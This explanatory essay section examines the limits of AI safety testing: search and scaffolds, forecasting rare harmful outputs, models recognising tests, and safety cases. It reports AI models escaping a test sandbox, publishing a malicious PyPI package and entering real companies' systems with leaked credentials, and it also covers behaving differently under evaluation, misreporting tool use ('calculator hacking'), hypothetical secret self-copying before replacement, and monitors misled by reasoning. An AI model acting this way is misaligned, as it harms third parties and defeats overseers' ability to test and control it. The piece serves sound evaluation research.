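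### Search, tools and users who adapt

Evaluators usually send prompts to a model through a programming interface, whereas most people use a chat website, often with web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people who used ChatGPT without logging in. The researchers took 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias and one on safety, and asked each question three times under each of four conditions, which produced 4,812 answers.

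On the safety benchmark, turning on web search reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 80.6% through the API, but only from 85.9% to 84.4% on the website. An evaluator who tested the API without search would have seen the highest of the four scores. Answers varied across the three attempts on 6% to 21% of questions, depending on the condition and the benchmark.

The conditions in which agents work differ even more from the usual tests. An agent is a language model with supporting software, called a scaffold, that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that short questionnaires do not show how an agent will behave. In their example, a questionnaire states that a model's developer will replace it tomorrow and that the model could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent would have to piece the same facts together from emails, lunch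 plans and a fire-safety policy. It could also take actions that no questionnaire lists, see what happened, and try something else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out when acting as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Such training, like the questionnaires, mostly uses short exchanges. A model may therefore do well on the questionnaires for the same reason it would score well on a random test split, which is that the test resembles the training data more than it resembles actual use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is still preliminary.

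Some users also adapt to the model by searching for wording that gets it to give forbidden information, whereas pedestrians don't search for clothes that a detector misses. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that such users can spread a harmful goal over many innocent-looking messages and use each refusal as a hint. Tests of single answers miss this. Users can also succeed by repeating the same prompt. If it draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a user who submits it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If a user publishes a prompt that works every time, the operating distribution can change within hours.

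### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Suppose a team tests a model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and finds no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is about three per 10,000 prompts. At 100 million prompts a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 harmful answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the team would need to test about 300 million prompts without finding a harmful answer.

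Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that has drawn only refusals may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and use it in three steps:

1. They write many prompts that ask for something dangerous and measure each one's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word, even if the text never appears in an answer.
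2. They take the ten prompts with the highest values and fit a curve to them.
3. They extend the curve to the much larger number of prompts expected in use.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate crash rates from near misses. If $E(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the fitted relation is

$$-\ln E(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. In this invented example, that factor is two thirds:

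| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A team that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts is likely to include one with a real chance of eliciting a harmful answer.

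Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts for the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is much more informative than "no failures found". The method requires someone to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, so it can't forecast behaviour that nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, though they accept that attackers may adapt, which would break this assumption. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they had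 tested.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Unlike a pedestrian detector's results, a language model's can depend heavily on its scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a test on machine-learning competitions in which the share of solutions by OpenAI's o1-preview that beat the median human rose from 13.6% to 59.1% with a better scaffold. In another study, a simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Evaluators therefore often treat a measured ability as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a claim that a model lacks an ability needs an upper bound.

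The usual reply is to leave a wide safety margin. Suppose that a harmful project requires ten steps in a row and that the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. It completes the project about once in ten million attempts. If better tools double its success rate at each step, it succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, which may still be acceptable for some harms. If they quadruple the rate, it succeeds about once in nine. A new scaffold improved o1-preview's performance about fourfold. The example leaves out human helpers, who could carry out the steps at which the model is weakest.

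A safety margin is most convincing when the model fails at the easiest necessary step despite good tools, many attempts and expert help. Testers also have to make sure that the model isn't just refusing tasks it could do. For this reason, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that have not had the usual safety training. A claim that a model can't do something can become outdated as scaffolds improve, so developers have to repeat the tests even if the model has not changed.

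### Models that recognise a test

Evaluations of language models often contain clues that they are tests, unlike the camera images used to test a pedestrian detector. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave copies of GPT-5.2 records of the model's own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of test, the copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests, but they labelled only 5.4% of the real conversations that way. The tests included some that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. The format often revealed that a record came from a test, for example through exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

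A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that recognition, so Williams and colleagues also had monitors examine the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked. In tests of its conduct, the model wrote that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% in real use. The monitors also judged such thoughts to have affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated real use.

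Evaluations in Anthropic's system cards show that models don't always write out all of their reasoning. Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, $(a-b)/(a+b)$, shows how little a passed test can support a propensity claim. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a test with probability $a = 0.99$. A model that misbehaves in use but recognises the test and behaves well during it might pass with probability $b = 0.95$. The measure is then only 0.02. More prompts of the same kind would hardly help, because the model could recognise all of them.

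Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things it would otherwise avoid, which is safe only if the surroundings really are fake.

### Security tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August.

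The models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database.

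In its July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information, and their written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In a September alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, which explained away the evidence that the targets were real.

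In the new assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the rest of the run were much more likely to classify them as real.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years reduced this only to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear limits on Opus 4.7's authority therefore changed its behavior more than evidence that the company was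 real.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included this edge case (in Koopman's sense), a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution among the permitted targets.

The July search found six harmful runs among the 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such runs were independent, a test of 10,000 would have had a 65% chance of including none. But four of the six attacked the same company, so they were not independent, and a test would be even more likely to miss them all. A later search of about 481 million records, including many from training and other tests, found no further incidents of similar severity.

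Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These figures don't estimate how often the models would do harm in use, because the program running the exercise tries to provoke misconduct. The newer models also took such actions only when their reasoning correctly described the surroundings as simulated. The results therefore can't show whether the newer models would stop if the targets were real, and testing that on real targets would be reckless.

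The configuration error is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack and further safeguards are active. That is plausible, but it is also a claim about how well a model's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another.

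### Tests drawn from real use

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. A grader then looked for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as lying about the use of a tool. The rates it found are forecasts, which OpenAI can check by running the same grader on real conversations after release. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness.

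In 84% of cases where the rate of a type of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The forecasts were less useful for predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, though they were better than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misconduct whose rates changed most. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 100 million conversations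 a day, a developer would expect 1,700 cases daily and get about 35,000.

Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the test software and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for any kind of misconduct would have been about 2.5-fold. A safety case could allow for errors of that size if its limits left enough margin. The method also detects only misconduct that its recorded conversations can provoke. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

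Agents are harder to simulate this way because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. Anthropic found that connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model, with access to the original code and records, imitate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to identify the real run in pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

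Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss, but the monitors need testing too. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the PyPI incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors, which Anthropic built to block escapes from test environments, caught the behaviour reliably.

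### Safety engineers' objections to frontier safety cases

Several developers now plan to include such evidence in safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) welcome the idea but object to how researchers have carried it out. They argue that most proposals treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at release. They compare this with aviation, where crash-free test flights are only one part of the safety argument. Aircraft are safe mainly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm.

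Feakins and colleagues also found a proposed safety case that cites evidence for the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. Its reasoning is the same as in the two-line argument about the pedestrian detector, but with the premises left out.

They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. For example, a developer worried about chemical weapons could change the training data to limit what the model learns about them, then use evaluations to check whether this worked. If the results were poor, the developer would make further changes. If they were good, the changes to the training data would help explain why.

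Developers still know little about how training choices affect a model's behavior. Anthropic searched its training records for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single one. The problem had become less common in newer models, although nobody had been tracking it closely. Aircraft engineers can calculate how a thicker wing spar will bear a load, but AI developers often still have to train a model and see how it behaves, so evaluations are likely to remain a large part of their safety cases.

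Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose safety cases that developers update continually with new test results and operating data. They also point out that many companies build products on a model that another company controls and may change without notice. A company that builds on such a model would have to name the exact version in its safety case and repeat its own tests whenever the supplier replaces it.
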